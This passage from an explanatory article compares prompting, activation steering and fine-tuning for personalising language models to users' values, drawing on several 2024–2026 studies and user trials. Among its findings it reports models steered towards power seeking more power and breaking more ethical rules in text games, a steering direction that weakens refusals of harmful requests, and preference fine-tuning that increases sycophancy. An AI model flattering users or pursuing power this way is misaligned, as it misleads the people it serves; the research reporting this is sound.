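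The third number of *t*′ is not zero, although *t* had a zero there, because removing *p* from *t* also subtracts the part of *p* that *t* lacks. Whenever two vectors overlap, removing each from the other leaves remainders that point partly in opposite directions. Steering with *t*′ therefore also takes away some of what prompting adds, which complicates any claim about what is unique to trained values.

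Han and colleagues added each vector while the model filled in Schwartz's questionnaire about itself, on the six-point scale. In a second version the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The vectors came from English text, but the tests were in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. These are the average gains over the ten values and five languages:

| Vector added | Qwen2.5-7B: questionnaire | Qwen2.5-7B: own words | Llama 3.1 8B: questionnaire | Llama 3.1 8B: own words |
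|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | +1.74 | +0.98 | +1.10 | +0.60 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 | +1.40 | +0.83 |
| Trained, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 | +0.37 | +0.03 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 | +1.05 | +0.35 |

(The steering strength was 4 on Qwen and 2 on Llama.)

On Qwen's questionnaire, removing the overlap between the two vectors cuts the trained vector's effect by almost three quarters and the prompted vector's by only about a quarter. The prompted vector seems to contain most of what makes the trained one work, plus something else that raises the score.

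That asymmetry nearly disappears when Qwen answers in its own words (the two remainders score 0.48 and 0.52), but on Llama it holds in both formats. The asymmetry also depends on the vectors' strength. At a strength of 4 instead of 2, the prompted remainder raised Llama's English questionnaire score by 1.75, while the whole prompted vector raised it by 1.02. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the three main models, both whole vectors at a strength of 2 raised the English questionnaire score but lowered the average over the five languages.

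### What the two have in common

Each layer of a model contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron adds its own fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly it responds to the text. Han and colleagues picked out the neurons that contribute most to the two value vectors, then sorted them into three groups by whether they push in the direction the two vectors share, towards the trained side, or towards the prompted side.

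On Qwen2.5-7B, shared neurons were the largest group at every threshold tested. Turning them up raised the questionnaire score by an average of 1.44, compared with 0.39 for neurons on the trained side and 0.86 for those on the prompted side. On Llama, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller (0.72, 0.47 and 0.64).

The shared directions are also arranged much like Schwartz's circle. When Han and colleagues projected the ten shared directions onto a plane, values from the same part of the circle landed near one another. The directions in which the two kinds of vector differ showed no such arrangement. This suggests that the shared part carries most of a value's meaning, including which other values it goes with.

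The individual neurons are harder to interpret. Some of the shared neurons for security responded to institutional risk and safety, according to automatically written descriptions. But depending on the threshold, only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons had an identifiable meaning related to values, so it is unclear what most of them respond to.

### What a prompt adds

To isolate what prompting adds, Han and colleagues subtracted the trained vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values. The differences were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Their average direction accounted for 48% to 68% of the variation among them. The differences should have had little in common if prompting only made each value stronger in its own way.

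Han and colleagues interpret this common direction as compliance with instructions, which is plausible given how they made the vectors. When the system prompt tells Qwen to value security, an answer that expresses security also obeys the prompt, and an answer that doesn't ignores it. The difference between the two averages therefore reflects obedience as well as security, whereas without a value prompt there is no such instruction to obey.

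The direction could instead have to do with talking openly about what matters to someone, which a value prompt also encourages. Han and colleagues' other tests count against this. Adding the common direction made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, which have nothing to do with anyone's priorities. It barely helped with strict JSON formatting, a task that seemed to be beyond the models anyway. (It also makes them less likely to refuse harmful requests.)

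Han and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared the trained and prompted vectors for power with a vector for altruism that other researchers had extracted using prompts. The trained power vector had a similarity of only 0.03 to the altruism vector, while the prompted one had a similarity of 0.23. Power and altruism have little in common as values, so the extra similarity probably comes from the prompts.

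A security vector built from prompted answers may therefore capture some general obedience as well. This might explain why the single vector in VIAS helped with whichever company values applied, since Mittal and colleagues also made it by comparing prompts.

### Saying the word and showing the value

Prompted vectors tend to produce the words usually associated with a value. When Qwen was steered towards achievement, the frequent words in its answers included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted vector, and "work", "project" and "high" with the trained one. For Ben, a prompted vector might produce advice that repeatedly mentions security, while a trained one might produce advice about six months of savings.

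Han and colleagues conclude that trained values produce more varied answers. One of their measures is the number of different two-word sequences as a share of all two-word sequences. The whole vectors differed only slightly on it, with 0.362 for the trained vector and 0.342 for the prompted one, and both scored 0.298 after a correction for length. The difference was much larger for the remainders (0.402 for trained and 0.203 for prompted), but these point partly in opposite directions, so some of the trained remainder's variety may just be the absence of what prompting adds.

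Prompted vectors affect a narrower range of vocabulary than trained ones even when the prompt doesn't name the value. Han and colleagues wrote new prompts that described the behaviour without the value's name or its usual keywords, for example by telling the model that it seeks out difficult tasks. They then measured how widely each kind of vector spreads its effect over the model's vocabulary. The score was 0.141 for vectors from the original prompts, 0.159 for those from the new prompts and 0.313 for the trained vectors.

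To test choices as well as words, Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games that scores how much a player seeks power and breaks ethical rules. These are the changes relative to the unsteered model:

| Vector added | Power-seeking | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Power, trained | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |
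| Benevolence, trained | −3.2% | −9.8% |

The vectors for power and benevolence moved the scores in opposite directions, however Han and colleagues made them. This suggests that the prompted vectors contained more than obedience and the right vocabulary, because those alone should not have changed the model's moves in opposite ways. The prompted vector had the larger effect for power but not for benevolence, so these games don't support the claim that prompted values generally act more strongly.

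### Is a prompt a kind of steering?

Han and colleagues compared two vectors, but Ben saves a sentence in his settings. *Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026) directly measures how a sentence changes the activations. Two researchers at Nokia Bell Labs have a model write an answer with a steering prompt, then feed the same answer through the model again without the prompt. They subtract the second set of activations from the first to find what the prompt added at every token.

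In this sense every prompt is a form of steering, but only because one can always subtract one list of numbers from another. The additions need not follow a simple pattern. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength everywhere, whereas the prompts' effects varied from token to token. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy (flattering the user) changed some tokens strongly and others barely at all. The strong changes came at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have turned towards flattery or away from it.

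The researchers then trained vectors to copy the pattern. At each layer, an activation *h* becomes

*h* + α λ(*h*) *z*,

where *z* is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and λ(*h*) is a number that a small trained function calculates from the activation itself. It can be zero, in which case the token stays as it was. Unlike ConVA, which brings every token up to a threshold, the new vectors don't even out the activations, and neither does a prompt. Training adjusts *z* and λ until the steered activations are as close as possible to those the prompt produced.

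The main test used three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The scores below show how strongly the answers displayed a trait, out of 100, when steering was set so that the answers were as coherent as those from the prompt:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference between averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
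| Copy of the prompt, one layer, strength varies | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Copy of the prompt, all layers, strength varies | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Copy of the prompt, all layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |

The copies with varying strength at all layers beat the prompt on all three models, though by less than a point or so on the two Llama models. A copy can beat the original because the researchers trained it only on answers where the prompt had worked. Surprisingly, given the paper's argument, the fixed-strength vectors in the last row did about as well once they acted on every layer and had learned from the prompt. Varying the strength by token clearly helps when steering a single layer, but most of the remaining gap closed when the vectors acted on all layers.

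For sycophancy on Llama 3.2 3B, the copy reproduced the prompt's activations well. From the tenth layer on, it matched them more closely than other prompts asking for the same trait did. So at least for a personality trait, one direction per layer can reproduce most of a sentence's effect.

A single vector can't copy the effect of every sentence in a prompt. For example, it can't carry the number in "include two sections", and on format instructions like this one, the prompt beat the vector copy on all four models tested. In AxBench, the copy beat the prompt by 0.140 on the 2-billion-parameter model and by 0.045 on the 9-billion-parameter one, but its answers on the smaller model became less relevant to the request.

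None of these tests used Schwartz's values. "Security matters to me" is more like a trait than a specified number of sections, so one direction might capture it fairly well. A profile that ranks several values is probably harder to capture, because it includes their order as well as the values themselves.

Combining the methods also improved compliance with the format instructions. With both a single-layer vector and the prompt, the models followed 83% to 93% of the instructions, depending on the model, compared with 62% to 86% with the prompt alone, but their output was somewhat less coherent. Two methods can evidently work by similar means and still have a larger effect together, if the prompt's effect is too weak on its own. That could also be true of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results on Llama, in which case the gain from combining vectors with text wouldn't show that the two work differently.

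### One push at the start

A prompt comes before the answer, whereas most steering continues until the answer ends. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether steering could stop earlier.

They start from attention, the part of each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a given token, an attention head (one of several such units in a layer) calculates a weighted average over the tokens available to it,

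*o* = Σ*aⱼvⱼ* / Σ*aⱼ*,

where *vⱼ* is what token *j* contributes and *aⱼ* is its weight. A prompt adds terms to this average, while steering changes terms that are already there.

Suppose the last token of Ben's question has a weight of 1 and contributes 2, and the tokens before it have a total weight of 3 and contribute 4 on average. The output is the weighted average, (12 + 2)/4, or 3.5. Adding a one-token prompt with a weight of 4 and a contribution of 10 changes the output to (12 + 2 + 40)/8, or 6.75. Steering can produce the same output without the prompt by changing the last token's weight to 5 and its contribution to 8.4, because (12 + 42)/8 is also 6.75.

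Zhu and Zhu prove that such a change exists for one attention head in one layer, if the model's weights meet a certain condition and everything else stays fixed. The right change depends on which later token is using the average, and for other tokens the error can grow as they get further from the cases where the match is exact. Longer prompts are also harder to match, both in the theory and in measurements on OLMo 3 7B, an open model. This is a real limit for stored values, because a full profile with definitions has hundreds of tokens, compared with about ten in Ben's sentence.

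In the second half of the paper, Zhu and Zhu tested behaviour by adding ordinary difference-in-means vectors only to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next four. They used Qwen3 (1.7 and 14 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion), with five goals: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a maths problem.

Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less damage to the models' accuracy on general questions or maths. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering did better on refusals and on giving the final answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers, so a prompt for plain text has to work against that tendency. If that is right, steering might help most with values that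 go against a model's tendencies, such as power in the study by Poole and Jahanbakhsh, though neither paper tested this.

The formatting tasks show that the effect can last long after the steering stops, since the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations. The early steering may leave a lasting change in the model's internal state, or it may change only the first few words, which then influence the rest. In one of their examples, steering a single token leads the model to open with "Sorry" and then refuse. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

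This can be consistent with the finding that prompts act on particular tokens throughout an answer. The first word is also a point where an answer can go either way, and once it is "Sorry", little further pressure may be necessary. A prompt continues to act on later tokens because it stays in the context, whether or not its influence is still necessary. Zhu and Zhu say that matching attention outputs in this way doesn't establish that prompting and steering are equivalent when a model writes freely.

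### Does a prompt only make a model play a part?

For the models tested, it is hard to maintain that a prompted value is only a script that affects the wording of answers. A prompted value and a trained one share many neurons and a direction that reflects how values relate to one another. The prompted vectors also changed moves in a game in the way expected from the value.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. Prompting seems to add a push towards obedience and a preference for the value's own vocabulary, as one might expect from an actor told what the character cares about. Some of this may come from the experiment, though, because Han and colleagues asked the model to act in some of their prompts. Of their five templates, one opens with "Let's roleplay" and another tells the model to answer as if it prioritised the value.

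The prompts in the experiment gave the value to the model, or to a character it was supposed to play, but custom instructions usually describe what the user values, as Ben's sentence does. A model might represent Ben's priorities separately from its own, much as a financial adviser can put a client's security first without being a cautious person. Han and colleagues didn't test prompts about a user, so the overlap they found between prompted and trained values may be larger or smaller in ordinary personalisation.

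The overlap doesn't show that trained values are deeply held, either. If prompted and trained values share mechanisms, the prompted ones may be more real than they seemed, or the trained ones less so. The vectors show what produces the answers, but not whether a model would keep to a value under pressure. A prompted value and a trained one could share most of their neurons and still differ in how well they hold up.

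The results also don't show what happens in the models most people use. Han and colleagues mostly studied models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, plus a few others with up to 32 billion. Zhu and Zhu's largest model also had 32 billion. Even within this range, the smallest model behaved differently from the others. A larger model might separate a user's values more clearly from its own, or its more extensive training in following instructions might make the compliance direction stronger. Outsiders can't check this for ChatGPT or Claude because they can't see those models' activations.

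## Do people prefer a model personalised to them?

Most of the comparisons so far used language models as judges, which scored the values in an answer, not whether the person asking liked it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 people. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic one, one with their details in its prompt, one fine-tuned on many people's preferences, and one that also had a user embedding learned from their own ratings.

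### Who took part, and what they compared

In 2023, 1,500 people helped build PRISM, the dataset Diaconescu later used to make toxicity vectors. They wrote prompts, rated replies from up to four models at a time, and described in two to five sentences how they wanted an AI system to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them came back. The returning participants were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, though nearly half lived in the UK or the US.

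The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The pooled model was the same Llama trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices, with no information about who was asking. The embedding model was trained on the same choices and also received ten extra tokens for each user.

Each participant got one of four versions of the prompted model, chosen at random. Half got a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and half got one with 70 billion. The prompt contained either demographic details, such as age, gender and employment, or those details plus a profile. GPT-4o wrote the profile from the person's demographics, their description of ideal behaviour, and their rated conversations.

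Everyone held conversations on four topics: anything they liked, something that represented their values, something controversial where they lived, and their emotional wellbeing. For each topic they typed a prompt, saw four replies side by side and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. (No one actually paid.)

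### How ten tokens come to stand for a person

In Llama 3.1 8B, the ten tokens of a user embedding amount to 40,960 numbers. That is far too many to learn separately for each person from PRISM, which has about 46 ratings per participant. Kirk and colleagues therefore built every embedding from components that all users share:

*e* = *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*V*ₖ,

where each *V* is a shared block of ten vectors and the weights *w* belong to one user. Training only has to find *k* numbers for each person. Diaconescu mixed four shared vectors in much the same way, but chose in advance what they stood for. Here, training finds the components as well, and they come without labels.

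Suppose Ben had taken part, and his ratings gave him a high weight on the first component. He would benefit from the ratings of everyone else with a high weight on it. The preference they share might be for cautious advice or for short paragraphs.

Training uses a version of DPO. For each pair of replies, it calculates

*m* = β [log(*p*(chosen) / *p*₀(chosen)) − log(*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected))],

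where *p* is the probability of a reply from the new model with that user's embedding, *p*₀ is its probability from the original model, and β controls how far the new model may move from the original. The training error for the pair is −log σ(*m*), where σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*m*).

In an invented example, training has made Ben's chosen reply twice as probable as before and his rejected reply half as probable. If β is 0.5, then *m* is 0.69, σ(*m*) is two thirds and the error is 0.41. Before training, *m* was 0 and the error was 0.69. Training adjusts the shared components, each person's weights and Llama's own weights to reduce the error over all pairs.

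Each pair also counts a second time, with a generic embedding in place of the user's own:

error = −α log σ(*m*, own embedding) − (1 − α) log σ(*m*, generic embedding).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The generic embedding captures what most people like, and the model uses it for anyone without past ratings. It would use this embedding for the real Ben, who has only filled in a questionnaire.

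### What people chose

People preferred the two fine-tuned models from the first reply, and still did after talking to all four.

| Model | First choice | Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | Rating, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
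| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The differences between the generic model and each of the others are statistically significant in every column, but not large. Kirk and colleagues estimate from the full rankings that the embedding model would beat the generic one in 59% of direct comparisons. The models ranked in much the same order on all four topics, including emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered.

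Personalisation accounted for about a quarter of the embedding model's advantage over the generic model. The pooled model, which treats everyone alike, scored 4.33 points above the generic model, and the embedding model scored 1.46 points above the pooled one. In direct comparisons, the embedding model would beat the pooled model 51% of the time. The difference between these two models was significant for the ratings but not for the rankings, and it fell just short of significance for the first choices and the prices after correction for multiple tests.

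The estimated gap of 1.46 points between the personalised and pooled models may be too high. Technical errors disrupted 6.7% of the conversations and affected the pooled model most often. The estimate comes from an analysis that corrects for these errors statistically. Kirk and colleagues also tried three ways of deleting the affected data instead. Both fine-tuned models kept a clear lead over the generic one, but the gap between them shrank to between 0.4 and 0.9 points. The standard error of the original estimate was 0.68, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

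The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding either, because the two models came from separate training runs with different objectives. A cleaner test would give people the embedding model with somebody else's ten tokens, but no participant used that version.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the individual part added so little because people share many preferences and pooled training can adapt to users through their questions. If people who ask about pensions tend to like cautious answers, the pooled model can learn to answer pension questions cautiously without any information about the person asking. Sorensen and colleagues similarly found that, on some datasets, a few shared profiles did about as well as one for each person. The embeddings may also have had too little data to learn from, with only about 46 ratings per person.

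### Why did the prompted model do so badly?

The prompted model may have done worse in the table than the generic one partly because its answers were shorter, and not only because it was told about its user. Its first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. People tended to choose longer replies, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the first choice.

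That association could account for much of the result. A reply 44 characters shorter than the generic model's should have about 0.82 times the odds of being chosen, and the prompted model's actual figure was 0.80. A reply 49 characters longer should have about 1.25 times the odds, and the actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the embedding model.

Kirk and colleagues repeated their analysis controlling for reply length. The prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings was no longer significant, and the pooled model lost much of its lead. The embedding model kept a significant advantage over the generic one on all three measures. They take this as a sign that the embeddings capture preferences people can't easily put into words. The correction may remove too much, though, since people are right to prefer a longer reply when it contains more useful advice.

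Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the four versions of the prompted model as minimal, but people rated the 70-billion-parameter versions 6 points lower than the 8-billion ones. That gap is bigger than the one between the embedding model and the generic model. This is odd, because a larger model would normally do better. Using demographics rather than a full profile changed ratings by less than a point.

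About half of the participants had the larger model, so it must account for most of the average penalty of 3.61 points. The 8-billion-parameter model's ratings with and without a prompt evidently differed by about a point at most. On the fairest comparison, then, adding text about the user made little difference to the ratings.

This is weak evidence about the custom instructions people use in ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and hadn't optimised their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better on leading commercial models. They also never directly gave a model the participant's own description of how it should behave, which is the closest thing in PRISM to a custom instruction. GPT-4o used that description to write the profile the model received, but only in half of the cases.

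Those descriptions would have been worth testing, because 92% of the participants who saw theirs again about 22 months later agreed that it still represented their preferences. Just under half made changes, which averaged 121 characters. Over the same period, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

### Preferred is not the same as faithful

The fine-tuned models wrote longer answers and also behaved differently in other ways. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and Kirk and colleagues estimated how much a one-point rise in each trait added to a person's rating, with length and the other traits held constant.

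| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy (flattery, undue agreement) | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The last column multiplies the other two, so it gives only a rough idea of how much each trait contributed. Specific content seems to have mattered more than the other two together. That is somewhat reassuring, because specific advice is usually better advice. But people also gave higher ratings to models that flattered them or behaved like a friend, and fine-tuning on people's choices increased both habits. (Profiles and stored memories can also make a model more sycophantic.)

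Kirk and colleagues measured which model people preferred, but not which one gave advice closer to their priorities, so the study provides limited evidence about values. Ben puts security first, but on a restless evening he might give a high rating to a model that called the start-up a brilliant idea. He might give a lower rating to an answer that fit his priorities if it reminded him of his savings.

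The ratings behind the embeddings have the same limitation. A PRISM rating records that someone liked a reply but not why, so an embedding may reflect a taste for friendly wording as much as a concern for security. Participants did choose one topic because it represented their values, but the embedding model's lead was not significantly larger on that topic.

### Can a language model predict what a user will like?

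Trials with hundreds of people are expensive, so researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, by giving a language model someone's profile and asking it to judge as that person would. Kirk and colleagues could check this method because they repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the real person's conversations with them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

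They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Four models make six pairs, and

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / 6,

so identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1 and random ones 0 on average. People aren't perfectly consistent themselves, which sets a realistic ceiling. Kirk and colleagues estimated it by comparing each participant's ranking with the same participant's ratings.

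| Compared with the person's ranking | Average τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% |

Across all participants, GPT-4o's results correlated with the models' popularity at 0.98 and 0.99. But the version given real conversations ranked the pooled model above the embedding model. Simulated users can evidently show that people like fine-tuned models, but they are too crude to show whether a model suits one person better than another.

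Some of the errors had nothing to do with the users. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. Real people showed only a slight preference for the last position. The simulated users also flattered the models far more than real people did, and they chose blander topics, such as remote work or universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration, and Israel and Palestine.

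GPT-4o failed to predict people's favourites, which is a good reason not to treat the value ratings in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study as forecasts of what users will like. The failure doesn't discredit those ratings, because they measured something else.

### Noticing personalisation without liking it more

People in the experiment also rated how likely each model was to have knowledge of their preferences and to be personalised to them. They rated the prompted model, which had information about them, 3.88 points lower than the generic one, and the pooled model, which had none, 5.54 points higher. In 79.4% of cases, their favourite first reply was also the one that felt most personal. So people may call an answer personal mainly because it is good, and Ben's impression that a model "gets" him is poor evidence that it has used his instruction.

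A longer trial at Google DeepMind made the personalisation easier to notice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a set topic, such as how they show affection or where they draw boundaries.

Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The control group's chatbot had no memory of previous days. The second group's chatbot received a growing summary of their earlier conversations. The third group's chatbot received a profile every day, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long intake survey. The survey covered hobbies, life events and psychological scales, and probably values too, since the paper cites a short form of Schwartz's value survey. Both kinds of personalisation were therefore text in the model's context.

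People rated the chatbots with a memory or a profile as more personalised than the control group's, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. But they didn't find these chatbots more useful, competent, friendly or appropriate, and they didn't feel closer to them. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days by about the same amount in every group. Personalisation didn't make the chatbot seem significantly creepier or leave people with more regrets about what they had shared.

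After the first day, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take their chatbot's advice than the control group was, by 0.35 standard deviations with a memory and 0.41 with a profile. The profile group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's, closing about half of the gap by the last day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice from a chatbot that already has information about you may feel presumptuous. That can't explain the memory group's reluctance, because their chatbots had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues also note that both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to personalise from the start, which may have changed the advice.

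The kind of text seemed to matter as well. By the end, the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. The profile group showed no such drop for friends or experts, although only the difference for experts was significant. The rate at which the memory group shared personal information grew faster, but they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did.

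No one in this trial compared two chatbots side by side, so the trial could have missed a small preference. Akbulut and colleagues planned it to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. In PRISM-X, the embedding model's total lead over the generic model was about 0.26 standard deviations, of which less than 0.07 was due to the individual.

### Letting users set the strength

Neither trial included a value vector. The nearest test with real users is small and concerns tastes. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2024) made vectors for preferences such as budget or luxury, touristy or hipster, and suitable for children or for adults. They had GPT-4o write example replies for both ends of each scale, trained classifiers on these replies, and took the vectors from the classifiers, much as in ConVA. On the budget-to-luxury scale, a positive strength steers the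 model towards luxury and a negative one towards budget.

A user then needs some way to set the strength. Bo and colleagues give the example of someone on a low income who writes "I want to treat myself!" and gets restaurants she can't afford. She knows what she means by a treat, but probably not how it compares with what other people mean. They built three chatbots that deal with this in different ways:

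- SELECT has a slider, so the user chooses the strength directly.
- CALIBRATE shows pairs of answers written at different strengths before the conversation starts, and uses the user's choices to narrow down the right one.
- LEARN adjusts the strength during the conversation. After each message, it estimates how dissatisfied the user is and in which direction she wants to move, then changes the strength by an amount that depends on both.

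Suppose a version of LEARN had a security vector and Ben replied, "That sounds far too risky." The program might score his dissatisfaction at 0.8 and the direction of the change at +1. If it multiplied these two numbers together and then by 0.5, the vector's strength would go up by 0.4. The program would also show Ben the new setting, which a custom instruction can't do.

Fourteen people used chatbots for everyday tasks such as choosing a present or planning a trip to Paris. The steered chatbots matched their underlying preferences better than one they could influence only through prompts. Participants disagreed about which design was best, depending on how much they cared about control, ease of use and being able to see what the chatbot had learned.

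The study had only fourteen participants, so it shows little more than that ordinary users can work with a steering strength. The preferences were also easy to check, since anyone can see whether a restaurant is expensive. Ben, by contrast, may not find out for years whether advice about a job gave his security the right weight.

### Which methods people find acceptable

After the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked their participants about six ways of personalising a model. Each person rated whether a method would be useful, whether it would leave them in control, and whether they would feel comfortable with it. These are the averages over the three questions, out of 100:

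| What the model learns from | Type | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| All past conversations | Passive | 64 |
| Demographics | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements on camera | Passive | 36 |

The active methods, which use what the user deliberately tells the model, averaged 74, and the passive ones averaged 53. Ratings for chat history varied most across the three questions. People gave it 71 for usefulness, close to the 77 they gave their own instructions, but only 58 for control.

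Custom instructions are therefore the most acceptable method, although the prompted model was the least popular in the experiment. User embeddings also have an advantage, because they come from ratings that people give on purpose. But survey respondents weren't explicitly told that users can't read or correct their embeddings, and those who value control might have rated the method lower if they had been.

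A value profile from a questionnaire doesn't fit neatly into the table. Ben would fill in the questionnaire himself, as with the active methods, but the resulting profile is a psychological description of him, and people were lukewarm about such descriptions. They might accept the profile more readily as text they can edit than as a set of steering strengths.

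## Do the changes reach conduct, and do they last?

If Ben asks a model to shortlist five of forty vacancies, the change has reached the model's conduct only if those five jobs are safer than the ones it would have picked for Mara, however warmly it writes about security. Most of the evidence so far comes from single answers that a model or a person scored for the values they expressed. One exception is the text games in which vectors for power and benevolence changed a model's moves.

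### Describing a trait and acting on it

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a persona in the prompt changes what a model does as well as how it describes itself. (A different Han led the comparison of trained and prompted vectors.) The study covered twelve instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to a Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

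The researchers used three styles of prompt to tell the models to be either agreeable or self-controlled, and had them fill in two personality questionnaires. To test the agreeable persona for sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. They counted a changed answer as sycophantic. To test the self-controlled persona, they had the model play a card game in which it decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier.

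Then they worked backwards, and asked how well each score revealed whether the persona was in the prompt:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + β*x* + other terms,

where *p* is the probability that the persona was there and *x* is the score, measured in standard deviations. When *x* rises by one, the odds that the persona was there go up by a factor of *e*^β. If β is 0, the score gives no clue.

| Persona | Score | β | Factor |
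|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Questionnaire, agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy on the dilemmas | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-controlled | Questionnaire, self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-controlled | Risk in the card game | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

The ranges cover the three prompt styles. The persona was easy to detect in the questionnaire answers but mostly not in the behaviour. At least one prompt style had a small but statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

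The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the gap. Han and colleagues picked sycophancy and risk-taking because these had shown the most counterintuitive results in an earlier experiment without personas, so other behaviour might follow a persona more closely. An agreeable person can also be kind without changing her mind about a moral question.

That earlier experiment compared the models' ordinary questionnaire answers with their behaviour on a wider set of tasks, including tests of social bias and of honesty about their own confidence. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that studies of people would predict, where chance would give 50%. The largest models did somewhat better: the direction matched the human studies in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3,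 though only Qwen3's result was clearly better than chance.

Ben's sentence may affect conduct more easily than these personas did, because "I care more about security than about excitement" favours one of his two jobs, while "agreeable" doesn't indicate which answer to a dilemma is right. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's residency example, the user's values changed the recommendation whatever form the model received them in. A shortlist of vacancies is harder, because most job adverts don't mention security and the model would have to work out what makes one job safer than another.

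### When the chosen action contradicts the stated value

Psychologists call the difference between people's professed values and their behaviour the value-action gap. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, measured it in seven models using 132 scenarios, one for each pairing of twelve countries with eleven topics such as work, health and religion. For each scenario, they had a language model write two actions for each of 56 values from Schwartz's work, one expressing the value and one going against it. Annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 and judged 88% of the actions correct.

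The models did two separate tasks. They said how far they agreed with a value in a given scenario, and they chose between the two actions. Each task used eight wordings, and Shen and colleagues averaged the results. That gives 7,392 pairs of a statement and a choice for each model. These are the mismatches for five of the seven:

| Model | Agreed with the value, chose against it | Disagreed with the value, chose in favour | Share mismatched |
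|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

A match in about 85% of cases sounds good, but the models agreed with most of the values, so a model could score well by approving of everything in both tasks. Shen and colleagues therefore used a stricter score that ignores the cases where the model was in favour both times:

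*F*₁ = 2*r* / (2*r* + *m*),

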